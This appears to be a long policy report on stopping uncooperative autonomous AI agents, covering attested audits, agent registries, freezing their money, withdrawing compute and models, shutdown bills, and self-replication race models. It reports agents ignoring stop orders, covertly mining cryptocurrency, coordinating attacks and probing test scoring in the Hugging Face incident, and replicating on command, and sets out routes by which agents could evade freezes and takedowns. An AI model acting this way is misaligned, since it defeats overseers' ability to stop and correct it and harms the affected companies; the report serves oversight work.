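If a developer keeps the code secret, an overseer has a digest but nothing to compare it with. Allen and colleagues describe a workaround in which a language model inside an enclave reads the private code and reports on problems such as known vulnerabilities and hidden back doors. The enclave signs the report together with the code's digest, and outsiders see the report but not the code.

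A cryptographic proof about an agent's code could in principle keep the code just as private. But Allen and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't show that the agent is running that code, and that open-ended safety questions are hard to express mathematically.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, sets out how to connect an audit to a running agent:

1. An enclave builds the program from the private source code and certifies both digests, that of the source and that of the finished program.
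2. An enclave audits the same source and certifies its digest along with the verdict.
3. The running agent attests the digest of its program.
4. The overseer checks that the digests match.

The overseer then knows that the running program came from source code that received this verdict. The chain is trustworthy only if anyone can inspect the software that does the building and auditing. Imamura's prototype of the audit step checks Python scripts with Bandit, a conventional tool that searches for common security problems, so it provides no evidence about how well a language model would do the audit.

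According to Allen and colleagues, it is an open question whether a language model could resist a developer who writes code specifically to fool it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), which made a similar proposal earlier, offers only a "soft guarantee". *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) lets the overseer choose the questions and keeps a tamper-evident transcript. Its auditor can run a small model entirely inside the enclave or send requests to a more capable one outside, such as GPT or Gemini. The outside model may notice more, but its provider could see parts of the private code.

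Imamura also warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Suppose a language model wrongly passes a faulty program 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Imamura recommends that overseers specify the audit they require. This prevents a developer from choosing a lenient test but not from repeating the required one. Overseers could also require a public log entry before each audit begins, so that a developer couldn't hide the failures.

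The method works for a model's weights as well as for code. In Imamura's example, an enclave certifies how well a model resists malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. An enclave could also certify how reliably a model obeys stop orders. Imamura wants a neutral party to host these audits, because a developer with physical access to the machine might be able to forge the certificate. If the chip maker later withdraws trust in the enclave version that issued the certificate, someone has to rerun the audit.

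### Registries of agents

An overseer could use a public registry to find out who owns an agent and which audits it has passed. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for such registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It provides for one registry of identities, one of clients' ratings, and one of independent checks, which could include attestations.

The identity registry relies on what owners write about their own agents. In the later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, the owner can also change the description or transfer the agent to someone else. De Rossi and colleagues' draft left users to check that an agent's web domain belonged to it. The later version includes an optional check, according to CryptoSlate, but an agent that controls its domain may still be dishonest. CryptoSlate quotes the standard's warning that advertised capabilities "might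 be non-functional or malicious".

The identity and ratings registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on the three by 13 May. Only about 12,000 of these agents, or 7%, had both a valid description file and a declared service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 53% of entries didn't link to a description. Gong cites another study that found many registrations but little activity.

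The ratings are easy to manipulate. Xiong and colleagues found that posting a rating typically costs about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The standard sets no scale, so a single extreme score can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Under the standard, users are meant to choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues say no system for judging reviewers exists yet. They classified 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated accounts of the kind one person creates to pose as many people. Removing those accounts' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with none.

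The registry of independent checks would hold enclave audits, which would give overseers better evidence than self-description and ratings. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of that registry on any of the three blockchains. Registration is also voluntary, so an overseer is more likely to find an abandoned agent there than one whose maker wanted to hide it.

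## Withdrawing money, computing power and accounts, and whom the law can compel

Even if an agent's maker has hidden it from the registries and it ignores stop orders, it still needs other people's services. Suppose the token-trading agent has become uncooperative. It pays rent in dollar tokens, runs on three rented machines, sends requests to a commercial language model and advertises on X. Each supplier can refuse to serve it.

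### What each supplier can refuse

To cut off an agent, a supplier has to know which customer it is. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, point out that blockchain addresses don't carry real names and an agent's trading may look like a person's. Suppliers also identify the agent in different ways. Circle sees an address, the model provider sees an account, and the machine's owner sees an enclave whose contents they can't read.

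Payments are a good way to connect these identifiers. If a known address pays for a rented machine, the compute market's records may identify the machine, and its owner can then cut the power. Mixers, which pool many people's money before paying it out again, can hide where a payment came from.

| Supplier | What it can withdraw | What it must identify | Speed once it decides | Who else may suffer |
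|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Use of its tokens | A blockchain address | Minutes to an hour | Anyone whose tokens are at the same address |
| Exchange or custodial wallet | Trading, and any assets it holds for the agent | A customer account | Minutes | Customers it flags by mistake |
| Model provider | Answers from its model | An account or pattern of use | Seconds | Others who share the account |
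| Cloud company or machine owner | The machine | Which machine runs the agent | Seconds | Other users of that machine |
| Chip maker | Its confirmation that an enclave is genuine | A processor or a version | Up to several weeks | Everyone who uses that processor or version |
| Online platform | An account and its audience | The account's name | Seconds | People it mistakes for agents |

### Freezing an agent's money

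Governments fight money laundering by using banks' power to freeze accounts. Marino and Juels argue that blockchains remove this power by design. Accounts "generally cannot be frozen", and nobody can halt or reverse a transaction. A harmful agent could therefore keep trading and use the proceeds to buy computing power, even after people had noticed it.

The record of Tether and Circle counts against the general form of this claim. Each company's token contract contains a list of blocked addresses and rejects transfers from them. Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over links to crime, most of it since 2023. The blockchain analysis company AMLBot found that from 2023 to 2025, Tether froze $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses and Circle froze $109 million at 372. Much of the difference is probably because Tether often acts on police requests, whereas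 Circle generally waits until the law requires it to act.

A freeze can be slow enough for the holder to move the money first. AMLBot reported in 2025 that a Tether freeze needed approval from several keyholders, and that the proposal was visible on the blockchain before the freeze took effect. In one case the delay was 44 minutes. By AMLBot's count, people had moved about $78 million out of addresses during such delays. Software that watches the blockchain could react within seconds, so an issuer acting against an agent should collect the approvals privately and submit them together.

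Marino and Juels acknowledge that issuers can freeze tokens, but note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers. Their claim holds for ether and bitcoin under an agent's own key, except in the rare cases where validators block an address. It fails for stablecoins. According to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), agents pay mainly in stablecoins, particularly Circle's USDC, because they need predictable prices. Circle, however, is the issuer that has frozen far less.

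An agent's savings may be harder to freeze than its spending money. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models 9,000 decisions about money without suggesting any currency. The models chose stablecoins for 53% of payments and bitcoin for 79% of long-term savings. The decisions were hypothetical, and the institute promotes bitcoin, but an agent that followed this pattern would keep its savings in an asset with no issuer to freeze it.

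Suppose the trading agent has $30,000 in dollar tokens and $20,000 in ether, and its three machines cost $210 a week. Freezing the tokens takes away 60% of its money, but the ether can still pay for the machines for 95 weeks. If the machine owners accept only dollar tokens, the agent must exchange some ether first. The issuer can freeze the new tokens too, but only after someone has traced them. A freeze is therefore most likely to stop an agent that has few other assets. If the agent's tokens are in a shared pool, the issuer can't freeze them without also freezing other people's money.

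Exchanges and custodial wallets, which hold customers' keys, can also block ether and bitcoin, but only what they hold. Allen and colleagues explain that in 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, classed exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only hold or spend it. An agent that spends its own ether looks more like an ordinary user, so the exchange is easier to regulate. Marino and Juels note that users can use exchanges in countries without such rules. An agent that can pay for everything in stablecoins may not need an exchange.

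### Withdrawing models and machines

A model provider can block an account within seconds. If the agent reaches the model through an intermediary, as TEE_HEE did, the provider may see only the intermediary's account and need the intermediary's help to single out one agent.

Withdrawing a model from everyone is a much cruder measure, though the US government seems to have done this without a new law. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reports Congressman Ted Lieu's statement that the Commerce Department "awkwardly" invoked an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for a time. Such a measure could harm ordinary businesses more than it harms the agent. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt businesses' work overnight. The trading agent could switch to a model that anyone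 can download, such as Costanza's Hermes 4, although a weaker model might trade badly.

Cloud companies can cut off individual agents if their customers have labelled them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent on Amazon's Bedrock service its own identity and revoking its access when necessary. This helps a company control its own agents, but someone hiding an agent has no reason to label it.

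Cloud companies can also affect agents that don't run on their machines. Wu notes that an Amazon outage in October 2025 took down Coinbase, Robinhood and other platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. An agent with a wallet at one of those platforms would have lost access to its money, along with all the platform's human customers, though an agent with its own key could still have made payments.

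Compute markets have fewer working machines than they advertise. Wu reports that one of them, io.net, lists 327,000 devices, a figure inflated by fake registrations in 2024, but that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. That is still too many for voluntary refusals to stop the agent. If 2,000 separate owners each had a 99% chance of refusing it, about 20 would still accept, and the agent needs only three of them.

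A rise in prices could be more effective. On Chutes, part of the Bittensor network, computing providers received 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as customers paid. If the trading agent used a market like this and the rewards ended, providers would have to charge 21 to 41 times the current rent to earn as much as before. The agent's 95 weeks would shrink to between two and five. Many providers would probably accept less, but an agent that relies on subsidised computing could fail when the subsidy ends, even if nobody is trying to stop it.

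Refusing to supply computing power, or charging for it, does not affect an agent that takes it without permission. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

### Withdrawing attestation

A chip maker can't intervene in an enclave running on a chip it has sold, but it can stop vouching for the chip. Intel, for example, publishes signed lists of the processor versions it trusts and the individual certificates it has revoked. A service that checks an enclave's attestation should compare it with these lists before releasing a key or money. The service can then refuse the enclave if Intel has withdrawn its trust.

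After Intel revokes the machine's certificate, the program inside the enclave keeps running, and if the trading agent already has its key in memory, it can still sign payments. The agent loses only what requires a new attestation. Suppose an outside key manager stores the key and returns it after a restart only to an enclave that passes the check. If the machine owner cuts the power after the revocation, the agent can't recover its key on that machine. Both steps are needed, because the power cut clears the key from memory and the revocation stops the key manager from returning it.

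Revocation can take weeks to work, because Intel's lists remain valid for about a month and some services keep old copies. It is also hard to limit to one agent. Revoking one processor's certificate affects everyone who rents that processor, and the agent can move to another. Withdrawing trust from a whole version affects every business that uses it. Intel has reclassified versions after security flaws, when users had reason to want the change. Doing so to stop one agent would be new, and every customer's enclave would then depend on Intel's opinion of other customers.

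### Four ways the law can fail

Suppliers may not want to give up a paying customer, so it matters who can compel them. In *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (2025), Hu and Rong, writing with Janna Tay, argue that conventional regulation fails against decentralised AI in four ways, which they call "invalidities":

- **Jurisdiction:** the system runs in many countries at once, so no state has clear authority over it.
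- **Technology:** the law may demand a change that the system's design lets nobody make.
- **Enforcement:** fines and prison can't be used on software as they can on a person or company.
- **Accountability:** there may be no identifiable person who answers for what the system does.

These obstacles make it hard to regulate the agent itself, but they matter less for regulating its suppliers. A court that can't locate the trading agent can still send an order to Circle in New York, whose contract already has the function needed to comply and which could lose money if it refused. Jurisdiction is still a problem when a supplier is abroad, especially on a compute market, where the agent can look for a machine owner in a country that won't cooperate.

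Holding someone responsible for an agent matters more for compensating victims than for stopping the agent. Wu says existing regulation can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but that it remains unresolved how to handle an anonymous developer who uses decentralised infrastructure. Victims may therefore have nobody to sue. But a court can often freeze suspected criminal proceeds before it knows who is to blame.

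### Tornado Cash: sanctioning code and prosecuting people

Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts on Ethereum, is the best-known legal test of software that nobody can switch off. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. Americans could no longer legally use it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed its code, and Circle froze about $75,000 of dollar tokens in its contracts. Use fell sharply, but the contracts kept running.

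Six users challenged the sanctions on Tornado Cash in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour. The sanctions law allows the Treasury to block foreign property, and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts aren't property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

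By this reasoning, the Treasury has less power over an agent's contract if its builders have given up control of it. A contract with an update key is easier to treat as property, because the keyholder can change it or shut others out. The ruling binds courts in only three states. It concerned the code and didn't hold that an agent's money is beyond the reach of sanctions. The Treasury can also still sanction a person who uses an agent.

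In *United States v. Storm*, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, and relied on his own actions, such as helping to run the website through which many people used the contracts. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those.

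The two cases show that a developer can be criminally liable for software that the government can't treat as property. Convicting Storm didn't switch off the contracts, though, and he had no key that could do so. Prosecuting the maker of an agent could similarly deter other builders without stopping that agent. But if the maker still has a working stop key, a court may be able to order them to use it. Builders have reasons both to keep a stop key, if they fear prosecution, and to destroy it, if they fear being ordered to use it.

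### The proposed US shutdown laws

The most detailed proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown order and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order itself and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

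The bill applies to a company only if it operates the system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. An agent whose developer has lost control of it has no such operator. A person who rents out a few processors, or runs Costanza for a day, earns far too little for the bill to apply.

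The bill could still reach the trading agent through its model provider. A large provider would have to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that Homeland Security identified as risky. If the agent then switched to a downloaded model on a rented machine, there would probably be no company left to receive an order. Homeland Security would have to update the bill's definitions every year, taking into account how developers distribute their models, so it might extend the definitions to cover other hosts. But that would help only if those hosts could find and stop the agent.

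The list of incidents leaves another gap. The clause on deaths and damage applies only if the developer or operator didn't intend the conduct, so it wouldn't cover an agent that commits fraud as its developer intended, however much it stole. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

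In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce it again. The Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, but the president had promised to veto Democratic legislation if they won, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. She also describes AI as one of the few areas with support from both parties.

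The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut down a model with the company. Its sponsor, Senator John Kennedy, said that anyone selling an advanced model in the United States should have to include a kill switch. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September. He objected that the rule was so broad it might apply even to software that helps doctors with prescriptions. Congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later, and neither bill had become law by late November. Kennedy's description makes the seller responsible, so the rule could affect how companies build future models, but it wouldn't enable a company to switch off a copy that someone had already downloaded and altered.

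WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but this power also depends on there being a company to act against. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways for organisations to discover agents, verify their builders and monitor them. The second bill wouldn't give anyone the power to stop an ownerless agent, but it might help suppliers recognise one.

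### California and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that set up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems, but the order itself doesn't require anyone to build one. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but only the models and modified versions they still controlled.

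Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. The article is law but doesn't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

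A builder who sold an agent in the EU for screening job applicants would therefore eventually have to include a way to stop it. The token trader probably wouldn't count as high-risk. For agents that do, the requirement applies before release. But someone has to be there to use the stop function, and Article 14 doesn't give a regulator another key if the developer and everyone else with the stop key disappear.

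A law that applies to one of the agent's suppliers avoids this problem. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in 2025 to regulate stablecoins, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze their tokens when they receive a lawful order. It takes effect no later than January 2027. Under such an order, an issuer can freeze the trading agent's dollar tokens even if the agent's developer is anonymous, dead or locked out, but it cannot freeze the ether in the agent's own wallet.

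## When the agent copies itself: replication against takedown

If someone freezes the token-trading agent's dollar tokens, the agent still has its ether. It could spend the ether on machines for new copies while machine owners shut down the old ones. Whether people can stop the agent then depends on how fast it copies itself, how fast they remove the copies, and whether all the copies need something that someone can cut off.

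### From paid-for tool to self-copying agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent could reach this stage. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, without needing people to take part. They distinguish four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
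|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools on long tasks, while a person supplies the accounts, machines and money | Ending its process or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the machine or account it runs on, however much money it has |
| 3 | Launch copies elsewhere and pass on its keys, memory and rules | Removing copies faster than they appear, or withdrawing something they all need |
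| 4 | Change its strategies, tools and code when conditions change | The same as at level 3, but a measure may work only until the agent adapts |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its operating costs:

expected revenue ≥ model + tools + machines + transaction fees + failed attempts.

There is little evidence that agents can do this for long. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which an advanced agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, though models have improved a lot since then. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but they don't give its costs. The agent in the Manifund trial earned $1.11 in a month. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needn't be good at everything, because it could survive on one narrow kind of work or earn money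 only some of the time.

Level 3 requires copies to appear faster than people remove them. On Spore.fun, removal outpaced copying, although traders did most of the removing unintentionally. Qu and colleagues consider agents like those on Spore.fun fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually a memecoin.

At level 4, the agent could switch to another source of income if the first one failed. Current agents are bad at changing themselves reliably, and an update can break something that worked before. If an agent sent a faulty update to all its copies at once, it could shut itself down.

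### The race between copying and removal

A birth-death process, a standard model of how populations grow and shrink, makes the condition for level 3 more precise. Suppose each copy launches new copies at an average rate of λ a day, people remove each copy at an average rate of μ a day, and what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others. If there are n copies today, the expected number after t days is

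n × e^((λ − μ)t).

This is an average, and a small population can die out by bad luck even when copying is faster than removal. Let x be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to the copy is removal, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or copying, with probability λ/(λ + μ). If it copies itself, there are two lines of descent and both have to die out, so

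x = μ/(λ + μ) + λ/(λ + μ) × x².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and μ/λ. If μ is at least λ, the population is certain to die out. Otherwise, the line descended from a single copy dies out with probability μ/λ. Since the lines from n copies are independent, the probability that all of them die out is (μ/λ)ⁿ.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.4, rates invented for illustration. The population then grows by about 10% a day on average. It still has an 80% chance of dying out if it starts from one copy, but the chance falls to 11% (0.8¹⁰) for ten copies and 0.4% for 25. The same takedown effort would therefore probably eliminate one escaped copy but probably fail against ten.

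If defenders raise μ to 1, the expected number of copies falls from a thousand to one in about 14 days. On day 14 there is still a 37% chance that at least one copy is running, and that chance doesn't fall to 1% until about day 22. The defenders also have to keep up the effort, because if they went back to μ = 0.4 after a week, when about 30 copies would be left, the agent would almost certainly recover.

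The agent's income limits λ if it pays for its machines. Suppose a machine costs $10 a day and setting up a new copy costs $100. A copy that earns $15 a day saves $5 a day and can afford a new copy every 20 days, so λ is at most 0.05. To reach 0.5, each copy would have to earn $60 a day. On the evidence so far, an agent that buys its machines honestly would multiply slowly or not at all. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

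### What a late start costs

Nobody removes the copies until someone notices them. The table shows what happens if a single copy spreads unnoticed at λ = 0.5. The third column averages over the possible numbers of copies when removal begins.

| Days unnoticed | Expected copies | Chance of dying out if μ is then 0.4 | Days until one copy is expected if μ is then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 0 |
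| 3 | 4.5 | 47% | 3 |
| 7 | 33 | 11% | 7 |
| 14 | 1,097 | 0.4% | 14 |

The model favours the defenders because it assumes that they remove a fixed share of the copies each day. A real team may be able to remove only a fixed number. If the team can remove 50 copies a day and each copy launches a new one every two days, the number of copies falls when there are fewer than 100 and grows when there are more. A team that could easily have removed every copy in the first week might therefore fail in the second, even if it works just as fast.

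Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns of automated machine rental and making it harder for software to sign up without a human. Identity checks also reduce λ. Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can affect how common such agents are but can't rule them out. But their condition for level 3 depends on rates, so slowing copying could be enough to end a particular population.

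*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "shadow population" of copies that an organisation thinks it has shut down. The organisation is still responsible for what they do, but nobody is overseeing them.

### What all the copies need

The formula (μ/λ)ⁿ assumes that people remove copies one at a time. If all the copies depend on the same thing, losing it stops them all, no matter how many there are. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that a supplier withdraws a service that every copy needs and can't replace. The agent then has at most a 1% chance of lasting 90 days, however fast it copies itself.

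Cutting off money is one possible way to stop an agent that copies itself. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: the copies could share one wallet, have separate wallets, or have separate wallets and pay part of any surplus into another wallet shared with the developer. With a single wallet, the developer can stop the copies from operating or multiplying by withdrawing the funds. In the mixed arrangement, emptying the shared wallet deprives the developer of income but leaves each copy with money for rent. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer one of the two arrangements that pay them, so early agents of this kind may have a wallet that somebody can empty.

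The copies may also depend on the same commercial model, key manager or compute market, which the suppliers can withdraw in the ways already described. If the copies inherit the original agent's obedience, they would all respond to the same stop order. Withdrawal has to take effect before the copies find a substitute, so it is better to act against several dependencies on the same day. An investigator who has found three copies may therefore do better to study what they share before switching any of them off, provided they aren't doing serious harm in the meantime.

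### When copies help each other

Copies that cooperate may also spread faster as their number grows. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow a biological model of animals that survive better in groups. In their version, agents jointly try to gain access to more computing power, and a larger group is more likely to succeed. The group can grow by making new copies or by recruiting existing agents.

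Suppose a group of agents tries to replicate once per round. Success increases its size by half, but it also loses a tenth of its members each round, so it grows on average only if more than 20% of attempts succeed. A group of ten that succeeds 10% of the time shrinks by an average of 5% a round, while a group of a thousand that succeeds 30% of the time grows by an average of 5%. Between those sizes is a threshold above which the population tends to grow, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

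Testing a handful of agents therefore can't show that a large group is safe. Crawley and Tanaka recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments and measuring how the group's hacking ability changes with its size. Developers already run very large groups. OpenAI, for instance, recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem.

The threshold could also help defenders, who may not need to find every copy if they bring the group below it. Cutting the agents' communications could have a similar effect by stopping them from cooperating. But Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that it predicts real numbers. They assume that the agents don't run out of machines to take over and that the share of agents lost stays constant, though a larger group might be easier to detect.

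The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a group like this can form. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where they shared vulnerabilities and coordinated attacks on other companies' systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. Crawley and Tanaka count this as growth by recruitment, because the agents that joined were already running.

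OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. At λ = 0.5, one copy would on average have become 90 in that time if nobody had removed any. But these agents were running on OpenAI's machines, so once the company knew, it could pause 1,200 of them as easily as 12. The incident is good evidence that many agents can cooperate on something nobody asked for and that people may be slow to notice, but it provides little evidence of how hard agents would be to remove from machines that belong to thousands of different owners.

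### How well models can copy themselves

Most measurements of copying cover only parts of the process. RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, consists of 20 evaluations of skills an agent would need to copy itself, such as passing a financial company's identity check or buying computing power. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

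To replicate, an agent has to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing, so its chance of succeeding can be well below its 60% success rate on the individual parts. If four stages each succeeded 60% of the time, independently, the agent would complete all four only 13% of the time. In the actual tests, the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get a copy running on a new machine and to keep access to it. The tasks were also simplified. The UK AI Security Institute says that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. No model had tried spontaneously in its tests.

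*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a stricter standard for self-replication. Without human supervision, the agent must deploy a working replica on other machines, complete with the model's weights, the program around it and the software it needs to run. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested something close to this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The researchers told models to break into another computer on a closed test network and start a replica there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate rose within a year from about 5% for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6.

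Claude can't reach its own weights, so it installed Qwen, a model that anyone can download. The 81% therefore isn't quite a rate of self-copying. Any further copying would depend on Qwen's abilities, which may be much lower. The experiment also measured only whether models can replicate when told to, not how often they would choose to.

Agents would find it harder to copy themselves outside the laboratory. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly", because the researchers had planted vulnerabilities for the models to find. He thinks even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. Large models are also easy to notice when they copy themselves, since each new copy means sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network. Malicious programs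 have copied themselves for decades, but O'Reilly knew of no case outside a laboratory in which one had done so with its own language model.

Other 2026 results are consistent with Palisade's. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University found that 11 of the 32 models they tested copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading program, driven by a language model, that researchers released in an isolated network. Its individual attacks often failed, but the remaining copies kept trying until one succeeded. A high failure rate therefore lowers λ, but not necessarily below μ.

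Allen and colleagues judged that full replication onto outside infrastructure is beyond current models, but they based this on tests from 2025, and these results make it harder to rely on. The laboratory tests still leave out paying for machines, avoiding detection and keeping copies alive for weeks. No model has tried to replicate spontaneously, but this is reassuring only about agents acting on their own initiative, because someone who wants a self-copying agent can tell it to copy itself.

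### What botnet takedowns show

Police and security companies have already dealt with software that spread widely without a central server. GameOver Zeus, which appeared in 2011, was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. It stole banking passwords, and the FBI estimated that it infected 500,000 to a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. Each infected computer kept a list of others and received orders and updates through them, so seizing a single server would have achieved little.

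In June 2014 the FBI, police forces in other countries and several security companies gave the infected computers false lists, which led only to servers the investigators controlled. They also blocked the web addresses the software used as a fallback. In July the US Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected computers were in contact only with its substitute server, although the number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%. By attacking the means of contact that every copy needed, the investigators had taken away the criminals' control long before anyone had cleaned most of the machines.

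A new version of GameOver Zeus appeared that same month. Prosecutors had charged its alleged organiser, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he was still at large. Kelihos, a peer-to-peer botnet that sent spam, came back repeatedly after security companies disrupted it in 2011, 2012 and 2013. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested its operator, Peter Levashov, while the FBI diverted the infected computers to its own servers. This worked better than the earlier attempts, which had left the operator free to build another version.

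AI agents differ from bots in several ways, most of which make agents harder to take down. A bot that loses contact with its operator gets no new orders, but a copy of the trading agent can keep making decisions by itself. A level 4 agent could also rewrite its own code to get around a countermeasure, which bots can't do. If an agent has no operator, the police have nobody to arrest. The owner of an infected computer usually wants the bot gone, whereas someone who rents a machine to an agent earns money from it.

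The agent has one important disadvantage compared with a botnet, which can hide on ordinary home computers because its program is small. A capable language model needs an expensive processor and a lot of memory, so far fewer machines can run it, and their owners are more likely to notice that somebody else is using them.

### Measures against the whole network

If suppliers couldn't cut the copies off and people couldn't remove them fast enough, governments might consider measures that affect everyone. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three of these for the research organisation RAND. He assumed an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The options were ones that a single country could in principle carry out quickly:

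- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area.
- **A global internet shutdown.** Governments would try to disconnect the networks through which the copies communicate and spread.
- **A specialised "tool AI".** Defenders would release another AI system to hunt down the copies.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that a study of ways to stop a rogue AI found none reliable, and that all carried great uncertainty, catastrophic side effects and formidable practical obstacles. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also cut off electricity to hospitals and water supplies, and would miss machines that were out of range or well shielded. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* explains that an internet shutdown could target the protocols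 that connect the internet's separate networks, but that the number of cables and the system's redundancy might make this impossible in practice. If another AI were sent to hunt the rogue AI, the rogue AI might turn it to its own advantage.

An incomplete shutdown of the internet could be enormously expensive and still fail. If ten copies survived and the rates returned to λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the population would have an 89% chance of re-establishing itself. The shutdown would also hamper the people trying to trace the remaining copies.

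Governments would need to know what they were fighting before choosing any of these. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what was behind the attack, because other countries' responses depended on it. In a global attack, nine days of uncertainty, as in the Hugging Face case, would give the copies time to multiply and could lead a government to blame another country for an ownerless agent's actions.
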